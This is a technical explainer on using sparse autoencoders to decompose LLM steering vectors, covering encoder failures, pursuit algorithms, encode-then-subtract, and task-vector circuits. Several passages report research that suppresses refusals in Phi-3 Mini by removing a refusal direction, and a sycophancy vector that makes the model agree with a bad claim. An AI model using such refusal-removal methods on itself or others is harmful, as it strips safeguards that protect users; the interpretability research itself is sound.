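Feature 14004, for example, is strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, so the vector points away from it, and the direct decomposition gives it a value of 0.00. Feature 3517 is rarely active on either kind of prompt, so one would not expect it to be in the vector. But the directions of the two features are nearly opposite (their cosine similarity is −0.82), so moving away from 14004 is much the same as moving towards 3517, and 3517 becomes active. Someone reading the decomposition would conclude that steering adds feature 3517, but Mayne and colleagues argue that it is more natural to say that steering removes feature 14004.

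Two dimensions are enough to reproduce this. Take two directions of length one with the same cosine similarity,

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.82,\ 0.57),$$

and let the steering vector be $v = -2d_1 = (-2,\ 0)$. By construction, it contains a negative amount of the first feature and none of the second. Now use an encoder with no bias or thresholds, whose encoder directions are the same as the dictionary's. The scores are

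$$d_1 \cdot v = -2, \qquad d_2 \cdot v = (-0.82)(-2) + (0.57)(0) = 1.64 .$$

The encoder sets the negative score to zero, so the result is 0 for the first feature and 1.64 for the second. Both are wrong even though this encoder has no bias, so removing the bias from an encoder isn't enough to fix the problem.

The reconstruction is also wrong. It is $1.64\,d_2$, or about $(-1.34,\ 0.93)$, which points partly sideways and misses about a third of the squared length of $v$. No other non-negative coefficients would make it exact, because any positive amount of $d_2$ adds a component in the second dimension that $d_1$ can't cancel. With a full dictionary, the SAE could cancel this component with other features, but that would replace one negative coefficient with several positive ones unrelated to the prompts.

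### Why dictionaries contain opposite features

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are very unlikely to have a cosine similarity of −0.82. But SAE training regularly produces opposite features, at least among features that are active often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied *dense* features, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They measured how nearly opposite each feature was to its best partner by multiplying the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions. A score of 1 means exact opposites. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. In effect, the SAE uses two features for a single line through the residual stream, one for each direction.

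The lines seem to be a real property of the model. When Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned almost no dense features. Removing the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect.

Splitting a line into two features, by contrast, seems to come from the SAE. Dorrell worked out the best SAE for a quantity that varies along one line, when coefficients can't be negative and the penalty on them is small. If the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, one feature is enough. Otherwise, the best solution is two features pointing in opposite directions. According to Dorrell, these pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative coefficients.

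Features 14004 and 3517 may not be a pair of this kind. A score of 0.9 requires cosine similarities of about −0.95 in both the encoder and the decoder, and their cosine similarity is only −0.82. Mayne and colleagues also don't report how often the two are active on ordinary text. But the dense pairs show that nearly opposite features are common enough to cause problems. If two features are exact opposites, "less of the first" and "more of the second" describe the same vector, and nothing in the vector favours either description.

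### Does a vector have a single interpretation?

Mayne and colleagues define a *global interpretation* of a steering vector as one that holds whatever activation the vector is added to, and a *local interpretation* as one that holds only for activations of a certain kind. They suggest that a steering vector might have no global interpretation.

Their argument is easiest to follow with two features that point in exactly opposite directions along a line. Let $s$ be an activation's position on that line. The first feature has coefficient $s$ when $s$ is positive, the second has coefficient $-s$ when $s$ is negative, and steering subtracts 2 from $s$. If the activation starts at 3, it moves to 1, and steering weakens the first feature. If it starts at −1, it moves to −3, and steering strengthens the second feature and leaves the first at zero. If it starts at 1, it moves to −1, and steering replaces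 the first feature with the second. Each description of the vector's effect is correct for its starting point, so we can't choose among them without knowing where the activation started.

Part of this is just a naming problem. The vector always moves the activation two units in the same direction along the same line. If we gave that line one label and allowed negative coefficients, "−2" would describe the vector wherever it was added. So the geometry alone doesn't rule out a global interpretation of what the vector *contains*.

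The vector's effect is less certain, because later parts of the model may respond differently along the line. An attention head's OV circuit is linear, so if the head's attention pattern stays fixed, subtracting 2 changes what it copies by the same amount from any starting point (ignoring the rescaling of the stream). But an MLP neuron that responds only to positive $s$ would react when steering moves an activation from 3 to 1, and not from −1 to −3. Mayne and colleagues raise the possibility that behaviour differs in this way but leave testing it to future work.

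Sun and colleagues noticed that certain dense pairs in the middle layers seemed to track different things in different texts. The two features of a layer 12 pair corresponded to facts about casinos and to looking for a buyer in one text, but to healthcare and to a press conference in another. To test whether the direction affected the output, they had Gemma 2 2B continue a passage without steering, with steering towards the first feature, and with steering towards the second. A language model then judged whether each continuation was closer to the parts of the passage where the first feature had been active or to those where the second had been.

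For several pairs, steering reliably moved the continuation towards whatever the chosen feature had tracked in that passage. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples of the features from the same passage, and 53% to 80% unclear when the examples of those features came from other texts. So adding the same direction made the model write about different subjects depending on the text. This goes beyond what Mayne and colleagues had suggested, because the meaning of each end of the line changes as well as which end is active.

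The experiment has limits as a test of their argument. The 11 pairs were the most responsive ones, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that each direction might have one abstract meaning that is the same everywhere but too hard for the judge to recognise. They steered with single dense directions rather than contrastive vectors, and neither paper measures how much of a typical steering vector lies along such directions. If very little does, the vector could still have nearly the same effect everywhere.

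The success of steering on held-out questions is only weak evidence for a global interpretation. The 50 held-out corrigibility questions have the same format and subject as the 290 that produced the vector, so the activations at the answer letter are probably similar. A local interpretation that held only for questions of this kind would predict the same result. Steering vectors also backfire on some prompts, which is evidence against a global interpretation, although there are many possible reasons for this. It seems likely that one description of what a vector contains can hold for all text, at least with signed coefficients, but that a description of its effects should include the kind of text used to test it.

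### Earlier failures and an untested remedy

Mayne and colleagues suggest that the two obstacles may explain why earlier decompositions contained irrelevant features and why reconstructed vectors often failed to steer. This explanation fits some of the earlier work poorly. Conmy and Nanda mostly gave their encoder ordinary activations, with the default component intact. The irrelevant features in their wedding vector came from the prompts, and a better encoder would have found them too. The other example is task vectors, which are average activations from prompts containing a few worked examples. Unlike subtraction, averaging doesn't remove the default component, so if the encoder handles task vectors badly, a missing default component is unlikely to be the main reason. The diagnosis applies most directly to people who put a difference vector into the encoder unchanged.

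The size of the effect will also vary, since an SAE with smaller biases would distort short vectors less, and all the results come from one SAE at one layer of one model. The arithmetic is general, though, and the diagnosis has become the standard account. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same two obstacles as the reason SAEs are hard to apply to steering vectors. Researchers still use direct encoding, but some now check it against other methods. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used it as one of three ways to rank the features in a refusal direction. The second method compared the direction with the dictionary's entries, and the third measured which features were more active on refusals than on wrong answers.

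To fix this, Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the coefficients. The encoder would receive only ordinary activations, and the differences could be negative. In cases like that of features 14004 and 3517, this would also show which of the two was active on the prompts. They point out that gradient pursuit, which doesn't use the encoder, avoids the distribution problem but still has to deal with negative coefficients. Their own proposal needs two SAE reconstructions for each pair, so there are two sets of errors. They had already subtracted coefficients this way to count the negative features, but they did not add the features back up into a vector and test whether it steers the model.

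## Can the vector be rebuilt from the same features by another method?

An SAE learns a dictionary of features and works out which of them to use for a given vector. Lewis Smith, a colleague of Conmy and Nanda, pointed out in their team's April 2024 notes that these two jobs can be separated. One can keep a trained dictionary, discard the encoder and find the coefficients with a general-purpose algorithm. Other researchers have kept the encoder but run it only on ordinary activations, then subtracted the results. Both approaches can rebuild some steering vectors from a few features, but the features they find depend heavily on the dictionary.

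### Picking features one at a time

Finding the best possible sum of, say, ten entries from a dictionary of 16,384 is computationally hopeless in general, so people use approximations. *Matching pursuit* is one of the simplest. It keeps track of the *remainder* $r$, the part of the vector that the chosen features don't yet account for, and starts with $r = v$. If every direction $d_i$ has length one, each step goes as follows:

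1. Score every feature by its dot product with the remainder, $d_i \cdot r$.
2. Take the feature whose score is largest in absolute value and add the score to its coefficient.
3. Subtract the score times the feature's direction from the remainder, then repeat.

Suppose a dictionary has two directions, $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, and let $v = 2d_1 + d_2 = (2.6,\ 0.8)$. The correct coefficients are 2 for $d_1$ and 1 for $d_2$.

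| Step | Remainder | Score of $d_1$ | Score of $d_2$ | Coefficients after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.60, 0.80) | 2.60 | 2.20 | 2.60 and 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.80) | 0 | 0.64 | 2.60 and 0.64 |
| 3 | (−0.38, 0.29) | −0.38 | 0 | 2.22 and 0.64 |

The first step gives $d_1$ too large a coefficient, because $d_2$ lies partly along $d_1$ and the algorithm counts that part toward $d_1$. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates the classic result that each step leaves the remainder at right angles to the feature just chosen, which explains the zeros in the table. But the remainder need not stay at right angles to features chosen earlier. After step 2, its score on $d_1$ is −0.38, and matching pursuit can correct the first coefficient only by picking $d_1$ again. Further steps bring the coefficients closer to 2 and 1.

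This procedure has no bias term, so a vector of zeros gets no features. Doubling the vector doubles every coefficient but doesn't change which features are chosen, so it no longer matters that steering vectors are short.

With enough steps, the remainder shrinks to zero for any vector that some combination of dictionary entries can produce. A dictionary has far more entries than the stream has dimensions, so its entries can usually be combined to produce any vector, even random noise. An accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features mean anything, though one that needs only a few features is more informative.

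### Revising the earlier choices

A better version, *orthogonal matching pursuit*, recalculates the coefficients of all the features chosen so far after every step, so that they fit the vector as closely as possible. In the example, it would reach the coefficients 2 and 1 at step 2. *Gradient pursuit* approximates this recalculation using matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly.

It relies on a convenient fact. The scores tell us which features match the remainder, and they also tell us how to change the coefficients to shrink it: up to a constant, they are the slopes of its squared length. So gradient pursuit adds the best-scoring feature to the chosen set $S$, then moves every coefficient in the set in proportion to its score $g_i$. The combined change to the reconstruction is a multiple $\eta$ of

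$$c = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with} \qquad \eta = \frac{c \cdot r}{c \cdot c}.$$

This value of $\eta$ makes the new remainder $r - \eta c$ as short as possible. The two-feature example gives the same results as the table, because the set contains only one feature at step 1 and one of the two scores is zero at every later step. With a larger dictionary, step 3 could add a third feature and reduce the first coefficient at the same time.

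Smith tested gradient pursuit on ordinary activations. With the same number of active features, its reconstructions damaged the model's predictions less than the SAE encoder's did. A random dictionary of the same size performed very badly, so the improvement depended heavily on the learned directions. Smith inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in how interpretable they were, but left the general question open. Smith also raises a concern, credited to Anthropic, that a powerful search may find features the model doesn't use, since a model can hardly run a long search to read its own activations. Smith thinks taking the dictionary from an SAE reduces this risk, because the search then affects only the coefficients.

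### Allowing negative coefficients

Matching pursuit ranks features by absolute score, so it allows negative coefficients. The gradient pursuit code in Smith's post doesn't, because it picks the highest score and resets any negative coefficient to zero. Smith's pseudocode for matching pursuit takes the absolute value before storing the score, which would turn a negative coefficient positive and lengthen the remainder. This is probably a slip, since the comment beside that line gives the coefficient as the dot product itself.

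In the earlier example of two nearly opposite directions, the vector was $-2d_1$ and $d_2$ had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with $d_1$, so the scores are −2 for $d_1$ and 1.64 for $d_2$. Matching pursuit picks $d_1$ with a coefficient of −2 and leaves no remainder. The positive-only version picks $d_2$ with a coefficient of 1.64, then stops improving because no feature still has a positive score. The bias-free encoder gave the same wrong answer. Gradient pursuit as published therefore still has the sign problem, which Mayne and colleagues consider more fundamental than the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

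Ranking by absolute score and skipping the last step removes the restriction, but the choice between two nearly opposite features can still be close to arbitrary.

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, allowed both positive and negative coefficients and found that both made sense. They worked with LLaVA-Next 7B, a model that answers questions about images, and made contrastive vectors between pairs of classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Adding such a vector at the image's token positions changes what the model describes. For example, when they steered an image of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic.

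One method decomposes each vector by jointly training a coefficient and an on/off switch for each of about 32,000 dictionary features. The training rewards reconstructions that point in the same direction as the original vector and penalises the expected number of switches left on. Unlike the pursuit algorithms, this method considers all the features at once.

Fewer than 100 features approximated the steering vectors well. Random vectors, a necessary control, were much harder to approximate, which shows that the dictionary suits the steering vectors in particular. Vectors rebuilt from only 20 features steered about as well as the originals. Features with positive coefficients were active on images of the class the vector steered towards, and those with negative coefficients were active on images of the class it steered away from. However, photographs of two kinds of object are an easy case,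 because the researchers knew in advance what each side of the vector should contain. This is rarely true of a behaviour like sycophancy.

### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

The other approach is the one that Mayne and colleagues proposed: encode the positive and negative activations separately, then average the differences between their coefficients. With $f$ for the encoder, the coefficients and the rebuilt vector are

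$$c = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\big[\,f(a(x,y_+)) - f(a(x,y_-))\,\big], \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,c .$$

This avoids both of the encoder's problems but adds a second reconstruction error. If the SAE's reconstruction error is $e_+$ on the positive activation and $e_-$ on the negative one, the error in the rebuilt difference is $e_+ - e_-$. Suppose each error has length 10 and the true difference between the activations has length 20. If the errors are at right angles, their difference has a squared length of 200, twice that of either error and half that of the true difference. If they are identical, they cancel. If they point in opposite directions, the total error has length 20, the same as the true difference.

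Averaging over many pairs reduces the random part of the reconstruction error, just as it removes incidental differences in wording. It can't remove error that comes from something the SAE consistently fails to reconstruct in only one of the two kinds of example. If the dictionary has no feature for the behaviour, that missing part may be what makes the vector work.

How accurately an SAE rebuilds the vector depends on the text used to train the SAE. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) applied encode-then-subtract to a refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The direction was the average difference between activations at the end of harmful and harmless instructions. They trained two SAEs with identical settings, one on the Pile and one on real conversations with chatbots. The chat SAE rebuilt the direction more accurately, even though it used fewer features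 per activation on chat data (an average of 57, compared with 75 for the Pile SAE).

They then took the features with the largest average differences, positive or negative, and refitted their coefficients to match the original direction as closely as possible. It took more than 32 features from the web-text dictionary to beat a single feature from the chat dictionary. The table gives the three largest differences in each dictionary before refitting. "Formatting tokens" are the markers that separate turns in a conversation.

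| SAE trained on | Average difference | What the feature is active on |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1.55 | formatting tokens after a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chats | 0.92 | the same, often after requests with sexual content |
| Chats | −0.79 | formatting tokens after a harmless instruction |
| Web text | 1.18 | formatting tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Web text | 0.99 | new lines and some formatting tokens, often in text about chemistry |
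| Web text | −0.84 | formatting tokens after a harmless instruction |

When the refusal direction is rebuilt from the features of an SAE trained on chats, the result is easy to interpret and includes a sensible negative feature that direct encoding would have missed. Rebuilding the same direction in the same model with an SAE trained on web text gives a muddled result. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE to learn a feature for them. The training text mattered more than the model, since an SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats rebuilt the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

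### Using the difference to build new vectors

Conmy and Nanda's wedding vector steered notably worse at medium strengths when rebuilt this way. Others have had better results by editing the list of features before turning it back into a vector. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, FGAA. It averages each feature's activity over the tokens of the desired examples and subtracts its average over those of the undesired examples. It then removes features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general and features that respond mainly to the marker at the start of a text, and keeps only the largest remaining differences.

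FGAA computes a vector that should produce the desired changes in SAE feature activity, rather than adding up the directions of the remaining features. To do this, it uses a linear map that Chalnev and colleagues had trained to predict how a steering vector changes the activity of SAE features later on. The feature list therefore describes the vector's intended effects, and the vector itself may contain different features.

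Soo and colleagues tested FGAA on the nine topics that Chalnev and colleagues had used, again multiplying a rating for the topic by a rating for coherence. These are the averages:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive vector | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| One hand-picked feature, using its own direction | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| The same feature as a target for the linear map | 0.365 | 0.347 |
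| FGAA | 0.470 | 0.398 |

On the 2B model, FGAA scored highest on eight of the nine topics. On the 9B model, it scored highest on four, and the ordinary contrastive vector scored highest on three. The table also shows that, on the 2B model, using the linear map with the same single feature raised the score by 0.225, and replacing that feature with a list of features from the contrast added another 0.105. Only the second gain is relevant to encode-then-subtract, and it may be slightly inflated because Soo and colleagues tuned the number of features separately for each topic.

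Soo and colleagues used no negative features because they found that these often made steering worse. This seems to contradict the result for the wedding vector, where a few negative features helped a great deal. They suggest that the opposite of a concept is too broad, so suppressing it interferes with ordinary writing. Their examples may also contribute to the problem. The undesired examples for the conspiracy topic include remarks about a phone battery and a forecast of rain, and one of the largest negative features represents weather. When the two sides of a contrast differ in so many ways, the negative features mostly reflect whatever the researchers happened to write. Multiple-choice pairs that differ only in the answer letter should have less of this problem.

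Researchers also need to test a list of features before trusting its labels. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared the most active features in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B on prompts with and without a formatting instruction, and kept those that stood out only with the instruction. For the instruction to answer in JSON, a data format, this left three features whose labels all mentioned JSON. Steering with each one separately produced valid answers 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the average difference in activations. For the instruction to write in lower case, the two remaining features seemed to be about audio and punctuation, yet steering with them worked 91.1% and 92.2% of the time, close to the 95.6% for the average difference.

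Single features can do better when researchers choose them differently. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen picked and labelled features using the tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, these features performed nearly as well as a light form of fine-tuning, but worse than prompting. The low score for a single feature in the FGAA comparison may partly reflect the choice of feature.

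### Refusal and sycophancy in Phi-3 Mini

The most direct test of gradient pursuit on steering vectors used Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Researchers trained several sets of SAEs for it and tried to rebuild a refusal vector and a sycophancy vector, with far more success on the refusal vector.

The researchers derived the refusal direction from a published copy of Phi-3 Mini that had the direction removed from its weights, since the direction itself hadn't been published. They compared an MLP weight matrix in that copy with the same matrix in the original model and extracted the main directions of the difference. The largest had no effect on refusal, perhaps because it reflected rounding in the weights, so they used the second. The result isn't a contrastive steering vector, and they tested it by removing it from the model's activations instead of adding it.

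Gradient pursuit rebuilt this direction from two features at layer 16. The texts that activated them most suggested that both were related to refusal and that one was more active on apologies. Removing the rebuilt direction suppressed refusals better than removing the original, without lowering the model's MMLU score. It worked almost as well as removing a direction that the researchers had optimised to make refusals less likely.

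A rebuilt vector can outperform the original if the features leave out noise, and a direction recovered from a difference in weights may well be noisy. But the researchers doubted that the result was robust. Three features came closest to the original direction and four performed best overall, while results worsened with more or fewer. The researchers measured this on 100 harmful requests, counting stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals and using a single model to judge whether the answers were safe. With so few requests, small differences between two, three and four features could easily be due to chance.

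The sycophancy vector came from the usual multiple-choice method, applied at layer 20. When asked whether everyone should eat candy for every meal, the unsteered model disagreed and the steered model said yes. Gradient pursuit rebuilt the vector from three features, none of which was obviously about flattery. One was active on answers, including some wrong ones, another seemed to track repeated phrases, and the third was active after the answer to a multiple-choice question. The rebuilt vector lost most of the sycophancy. It made the model open with agreement and then contradict it, as in "Yes, I agree that eating candy for every meal is not a good idea". However, the replies stayed readable at strengths where the original vector produced gibberish.

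Surprisingly for a sycophancy vector, its feature for repeated phrases carried information about correctness, which labels alone would not have revealed. The researchers gave the model MMLU questions with each of the four possible answers in turn and checked which answer activated the feature most. It was the correct one 56.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.8% for Phi-3 Mini's own answers. But three other features did equally well, and the sycophancy features were much weaker on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The feature may track something about MMLU-style questions that usually goes with a correct answer.

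The researchers repeated the sycophancy experiment on Gemma and Gemma 2 and found no small combination of features that reproduced the steering. The dictionaries may have lacked the right features, or sycophancy in those models may involve many small contributions, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### When different methods pick the same features

The researchers also ran FISTA, an algorithm that adjusts all the coefficients together and penalises their total size, which pushes most of them to zero. When they set the penalty to leave two features, the same two refusal features remained. Encode-then-subtract on harmful and harmless prompts also ranked these features first and second.

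The agreement between gradient pursuit and FISTA is the weaker evidence, because both methods approximate the same vector with a small number of features from the same dictionary. It does rule out one kind of accident, since a poor first choice in gradient pursuit, which is greedy, could have led to different features. Encode-then-subtract is a much better check because it starts from the model's activations on prompts, without using the direction recovered from the weights, and still produces the same features.

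Methods that agree on the top two features may still disagree further down the list. Smith compared gradient pursuit with an encoder on ordinary activations and found that the two gave similar coefficients to a feature when it was strongly active, but almost uncorrelated ones when it was weakly active. A behaviour that depends on a few strong features should therefore look much the same under any of these methods. If sycophancy depends on many weak features, the choice of method could change most of the list.

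All three methods also used the same dictionary, and another dictionary may not contain the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features were trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared across different seeds. Two teams could therefore use the same model, text and algorithm and still explain a steering vector with different features. Common, strongly active features may be more stable than this figure suggests, but nobody checked whether the two refusal features would reappear in a retrained dictionary.

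Agreement also doesn't show that each feature in the sum affects the model. The same researchers again used two features to rebuild a Phi-3 vector, this one making answers to an arithmetic question begin with an asterisk. Steering with one feature turned the model's text towards arithmetic problems, but steering with the other had no interesting effect until it was strong enough to break the model.

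## What happens when features are chosen by their effect on the model?

Gradient pursuit selects a few features that add up to a given vector, but some or all of them may represent parts of the vector that have no effect on the model. Kharlapenko and colleagues instead chose features by their effect. For task vectors, which make a model perform a simple task such as giving the opposite of a word, they kept the features that made the right answer more likely, then looked for the earlier features that activate these. Many of the features they found make sense for the task and are also active when the model does the task without steering, but it is less certain that the original vectors worked through them.

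### What a task vector contains

A language model given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" will usually answer "slow", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. A prompt with worked examples is called *few-shot*, and one without any is called *zero-shot*.

The model predicts each answer at the arrow, so the residual stream there should contain some information about which task to perform. To extract it, researchers average the stream at a single layer over the arrow tokens of many few-shot prompts for one task. This average is the *task vector*. Adding the antonym vector at the arrow of the zero-shot prompt "fast →" makes the model more likely to answer "slow". Kharlapenko and colleagues used 23 tasks, including antonyms, translation, verb tenses, capital cities and people's professions. They did most of their work at layer 12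 of Gemma 1 2B, an 18-layer model from Google.

Vectors of this kind seem to encode instructions more than answers. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) subtracted average activations on zero-shot prompts from those on few-shot prompts, for 12 tasks in six models. Steering with some of the resulting vectors produced the right answer more than 90% of the time, but projecting those vectors onto the model's vocabulary gave incoherent lists of words. A dictionary of features might reveal more about them than the vocabulary projection did.

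Averaging makes task vectors hard for an SAE to decompose. If a feature for animals has a coefficient of 8 at the one arrow in ten that follows an animal's name, and zero elsewhere, its average coefficient is 0.8, which might never occur at any single arrow. The same happens with every other topic in the examples. The task vector is therefore a blend of many activations that may resemble none of them, and the SAE was not trained on such blends.

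When Kharlapenko and colleagues encoded task vectors directly, more than ten features were active on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The reconstructed vectors also had noticeably less effect than the originals. As a starting point for their own method, they encoded each activation separately and averaged the coefficients, which worked about as well as encoding the average. Because separate encoding gives the encoder only ordinary activations, the irrelevant features may come mostly from the averaging itself.

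### Cleaning a task vector

*Task vector cleaning* starts from the cluttered list and adjusts the coefficients until the model answers well with few features:

1. Encode the task vector with the SAE to get a starting coefficient $\theta_i$ for each feature.
2. Rebuild a vector from the coefficients, $v_\theta = W_{\text{dec}}\,\theta + b_{\text{dec}}$.
3. Add $v_\theta$ at the arrows of 24 zero-shot examples and measure the model's prediction loss on the correct answers.
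4. Change the coefficients slightly to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i| .$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the number of active features has stayed the same for 50 rounds.

The second term in the formula penalizes coefficients. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a feature with a coefficient of 10 adds 0.1 to the total, so dropping the feature lowers the total if it raises the prediction loss by less than 0.1. The decoder doesn't use coefficients below a feature's threshold, so a feature drops out completely once its coefficient shrinks below that level. On Gemma 1 2B, the process takes 100 to 200 rounds, or about 40 seconds.

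Cleaning can reweight or remove the features the encoder found, but it can't add new ones, because a coefficient that starts at zero has no influence on the loss. The method depends heavily on its starting coefficients, and in preliminary experiments on Phi-3 Mini it failed when they were random. It also needs examples with correct answers. Such examples are easy to get for antonyms, but for a behaviour such as sycophancy someone would have to write the sycophantic replies first.

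Kharlapenko and colleagues compared cleaned vectors with the originals, with direct encoding, and with gradient pursuit using 5 and 20 features. On Gemma 1 2B, cleaned vectors improved the model's predictions about as much as the originals did up to layer 14, but improved them less at later layers. Gradient pursuit couldn't preserve the effect with so few features, and cleaning almost always did better when the researchers varied the number of features. Across Gemma 1 2B, Phi-3 Mini, and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, cleaning removed 50% to 80% of the active features without weakening the vectors, and often made them more effective. At layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B, the cleaned vectors for most tasks had 5 to 15 features.

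Gradient pursuit probably failed because averaging keeps the default component, which is unrelated to any particular task. In some of the Phi-3 task vectors, the roughly 30 largest features were dense, meaning they were active on a large share of all text. If limited to five or even twenty features, the algorithm would select only dense ones from these vectors.

The comparison somewhat favours cleaning, which trains on the same kind of loss that the test measures, while gradient pursuit doesn't use the task at all. Kharlapenko and colleagues evaluated on 24 new pairs, so memorisation alone can't explain the cleaned vectors' results. There is also some evidence that these vectors generalise beyond single words. In Phi-3 Mini, a vector made from single-word English-to-Spanish translations had a loss of 18.1 on whole-sentence translation, and cleaning reduced this to 14.7.

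### Task-execution features

The cleaned vectors contained what Kharlapenko and colleagues call *task-execution features*. In ordinary text, these features are active where the model is about to do the task, and most active on the token just before the task is complete. In the phrase "hot and cold", for example, the antonym feature is active on "and". The texts that most activate the feature for translating into English include foreign phrases followed by an English translation in brackets, such as "joie de vivre (joy of life)".

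In few-shot prompts, 89.8% of the total activation of these features is on arrow tokens. This is partly because the task vectors came from arrow tokens. But the dense features in the same vectors are active on many kinds of tokens, so the figure still shows that cleaning picked out features particular to this position. The examples from ordinary text are more independent evidence, because they contain no arrows and most have no lists of examples.

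The labels can be narrower than what the features do. For example, the feature labeled as turning a present-tense verb into the past tense is active wherever the next word should be a past-tense verb, and isn't especially active on pairs of present-tense and past-tense verbs. "Write a past-tense verb next" is probably a better description.

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested each feature alone by adding it at the arrow of zero-shot prompts and measuring the change in loss on all the tasks. They always used a strength of 15, which had worked well in preliminary tests. Most features with a large effect on one task had little effect on unrelated ones. The published chart makes this separation look cleaner than it was, because they rescaled the results for each task, set small values to zero and left out features whose effects were weak everywhere. Without this filtering, each task vector has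 a few features that clearly help with its own task, and the rest have weaker and less specific effects.

Translation was the main exception. The tasks of translating English into French, Spanish and Italian share one feature for switching from English to a foreign language. (The paper's text attributes it to the tasks of translating into English, which looks like a slip.) This shared feature can't determine the target language. The cleaned vectors also contain features that are active on foreign text, and these probably determine it. The model therefore seems to build "translate into Spanish" from two reusable parts, which a list of coefficients for a single task wouldn't show.

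Subtracting the features gave much less specific results. Kharlapenko and colleagues subtracted one feature at every arrow in few-shot prompts with 32 examples each and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. Some features lowered accuracy on the expected task, but many lowered it on other tasks too, and features with no connection to any task also had large effects. Some of this may be general damage from strong steering. Adding a feature isn't enough to establish its role, because a feature can trigger a task even if the model doesn't depend on it when examples are available.

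### Adapting sparse feature circuits

To find out which features the model uses on few-shot prompts, without any steering, Kharlapenko and colleagues turned to *sparse feature circuits*. Marks and colleagues had developed this method in 2024 on models with about a thirtieth as many parameters. It splits the activations throughout a model into features and estimates how much each one contributes to the output. SAEs cover the residual stream and the attention outputs, and transcoders cover the MLP layers. For a feature with coefficient $f_i$, attribution patching estimates that setting it to zero changes the score $m$ for the model's answers by

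$$-f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} .$$

The features with the largest estimated effects become the *nodes* of the circuit. The same kind of calculation, applied to pairs of nodes, gives the connections between them. Reconstruction errors can also be nodes, so a circuit may include parts that nobody can label.

The original method needed changes to work on Gemma 1 2B, partly because few-shot prompts repeat the same structure many times. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore sorted the tokens into types: the instruction, the inputs, the arrows, the outputs, the line breaks and everything else. They made one node for each combination of a feature and a token type, adding up the feature's effects over all tokens of that type. For example, an antonym feature on arrows is a different node from the same feature on outputs.

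They also changed the score to cover every answer in the prompt except the first, which gave features for the task itself more weight. The usual score is the probability of the last answer, but by then the model can rely heavily on copying patterns from earlier pairs. The task features often appeared to have strongly negative effects on those pairs.

Finally, Kharlapenko and colleagues limited the search to layers 10 to 17. Early layers mostly process individual tokens, and the gradient estimates there were poor. When they disabled nodes to check the estimates, the correlation between estimated and true effects was low before layer 6, and for attention and MLP features it was adequate only in the last third of the model. The circuits therefore leave out how the model first recognises the words in the examples.

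### Task-detection features

The circuits contained a second type of feature earlier in the model, *task-detection features*, which are active where a task has just been completed. In "hot → cold", the antonym detector is active on "cold", and the execution feature is active on the next arrow. The table shows how each type's activation is spread across the tokens of a few-shot prompt.

| Token type | Task-execution features | Task-detection features |
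|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.2% | 3.22% |
| Arrow | 89.80% | 0.0% |
| Output | 6.46% | 96.76% |
| Line break | 0.54% | 0.01% |
| Instruction | 0.00% | 0.0% |

This suggests how the model learns from the examples. On each output, a detection feature represents what kind of pair has just occurred. Attention heads then carry this information to later arrows, where it activates the matching execution feature, partly through the MLP layers. In one antonym circuit, a single attention feature connects the detection feature to execution features in both an MLP layer and the residual stream.

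To test the connection, Kharlapenko and colleagues took the strongest detection feature and the strongest execution feature for each task. They removed the detection feature's direction at layer 11 and measured how much the execution feature's activation fell. They kept the attention patterns fixed, so any change had to come from what the attention heads copied and how the MLP layers responded.

Removing a detector substantially reduced the activation of its matching execution feature. Removing the detector for one translation task also affected the other translation tasks, which fits the features they share. The connection was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning a verb into its "-ing" form. For professions, the reason may be that the SAE had several narrow detectors, including one for journalism, instead of a single one. Removing only the strongest would then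 leave the rest in place. This explanation fits the verb task less well, because that task had a clear detector, active on phrases such as "by sending".

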